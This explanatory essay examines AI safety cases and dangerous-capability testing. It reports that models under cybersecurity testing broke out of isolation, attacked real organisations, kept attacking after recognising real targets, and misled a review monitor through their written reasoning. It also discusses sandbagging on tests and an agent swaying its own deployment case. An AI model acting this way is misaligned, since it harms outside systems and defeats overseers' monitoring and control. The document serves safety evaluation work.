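Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who give it ten attempts have a 90% chance of seeing no success, but over 100 attempts in real use the model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools, memory or more context could raise the rate further. RobotCorp's team recorded that its tests might understate what its agent could do, because the agent would have additions that the tested model lacked.

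A model could also recognise a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes tests of situational awareness especially hard to interpret, because a low score could mean that the model has little awareness, or that it has enough to notice the test and hide that awareness. Barrett and colleagues found no measures against sandbagging in that set of tests.

They also found the tests narrow and less realistic than actual use, and judged that the results only weakly supported the claim. The other part of the argument also has a gap, because an agent might do harm quickly or by brute force, without stealth. DeepMind's case also relied on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get when they buy the model, so RobotCorp could not use the conclusion even if it was true at Google. The team kept this branch in its draft but expects to delete it, and doubts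 that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Testing models for dangerous abilities can put real systems at risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

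In the exercises, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models had internet access, although their instructions said otherwise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one case, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. In another, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

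Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence of similar intrusions in an initial check of its own tests (METR, 2026).

Both companies had a hazard analysis of the model in mind, since finding out what it could do was the purpose of the exercise. What was missing was an adequate analysis of the test. It could have started from the hazard "a model attacks a system outside the exercise" and asked what would prevent it:

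| Protection | Its state |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Left open by mistake, and not properly checked before the runs |
| Safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products | Switched off, to measure the model's full ability |
| Limits on targets in the instructions | None |
| Monitoring and review of the runs | Did not reveal the incidents until July and August |

As with Uber's test car, there was a reason to switch off the safeguards, but doing so left isolation as the main protection. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was starting a run while the connection was open. Anthropic and Irregular had the same mistaken view of the network, and the instructions to the model repeated it, so none of these sources could be used to correct the others. A separate check of every connection before each run would have been a simple constraint.

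Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run if a model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. OpenAI's case shows that even a correct setup is not enough, because a capable model may find a way through the boundary. Testers therefore have to consider that the model itself may cause its containment to fail.

### What the models did with the open connection

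In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what their developers intend). By September it had changed its assessment, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. Its pre-release audits had not warned of behaviour this serious.

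Both explanations are partly right. The intrusions required both an open connection and a model that would use it, so fixing the network alone would leave the second cause in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

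In one of the four incidents, the model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. A tester who saw only the original run would have wrongly concluded that the model could be relied on to stop.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, with no permitted solution, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These results are good evidence that the behaviour was not a single accident, but they are not failure rates for ordinary use, because another AI system steered each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions occur in real work.

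In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the simulated situation as fake. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous. A model's claim that a situation is fake also does not establish how it would act in a real one, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while it was attacking real systems.

The written reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor, of a kind it uses to review records afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the reasoning, but about half when it saw only the actions and their results. This partly supports RobotCorp's plan to withhold the agent's explanation from reviewers at first. The support is only partial because, in the incident with the model that stopped, the monitor relied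 on the written reasoning and flagged nothing without it.

### Whether safety cases suit general-purpose models

Supporters of safety cases for these models point out that no checklist or benchmark covers systems whose abilities developers discover only after training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues that a safety case can accommodate such discoveries because it links each claim to the evidence it depends on, and developers can revise the claim when a test finds something new. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for the US Department of Defense. Their top claim covers a system only within a defined scope, and confidence in it lapses unless someone keeps checking the system in use.

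RobotCorp provides the best support for this view. Writing the case led the team to discover that a borrowed argument was unsuitable, add controls and stop a premature deployment. A list of benchmark scores would probably not have led to any of these results.

One objection to safety cases is that a tidy argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Barrett and colleagues, who share this worry, warn that companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and that AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody in the company really understands. An agent might also influence the case for its own deployment. Barrett and colleagues want whoever approves a system to show that they understand the argument, for instance by explaining it unaided and finding a planted error. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them.

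Developers also tend to describe risk in words instead of rates. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". That may be a fair judgement, but a reader cannot compare it with a numerical safety target.

The usefulness of an outside review depends on how much the reviewers can see. METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found most of the evidence clearly presented but wanted more analysis in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the company's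 internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access, including to employees and to records from other periods.

On present evidence, the objectors are right to reject broad claims that a general-purpose model is safe, because its uses are too varied and the tests too easy to misread to show that harm is unlikely. The supporters have the better argument about narrower systems. A company can, for example, define what its document assistant is for, plant wrong answers and count how many its staff catch.

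Such companies still need better information from the developers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply each model with a safety case for its use as a component, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. The safety case would state the conditions under which its claims hold, describe the known ways the model fails, and include test results that customers can use to design their own controls. RobotCorp would then know which of Google's protections it had to replace, but it would still have to plant the faults, run the drills and test its own reviewers.
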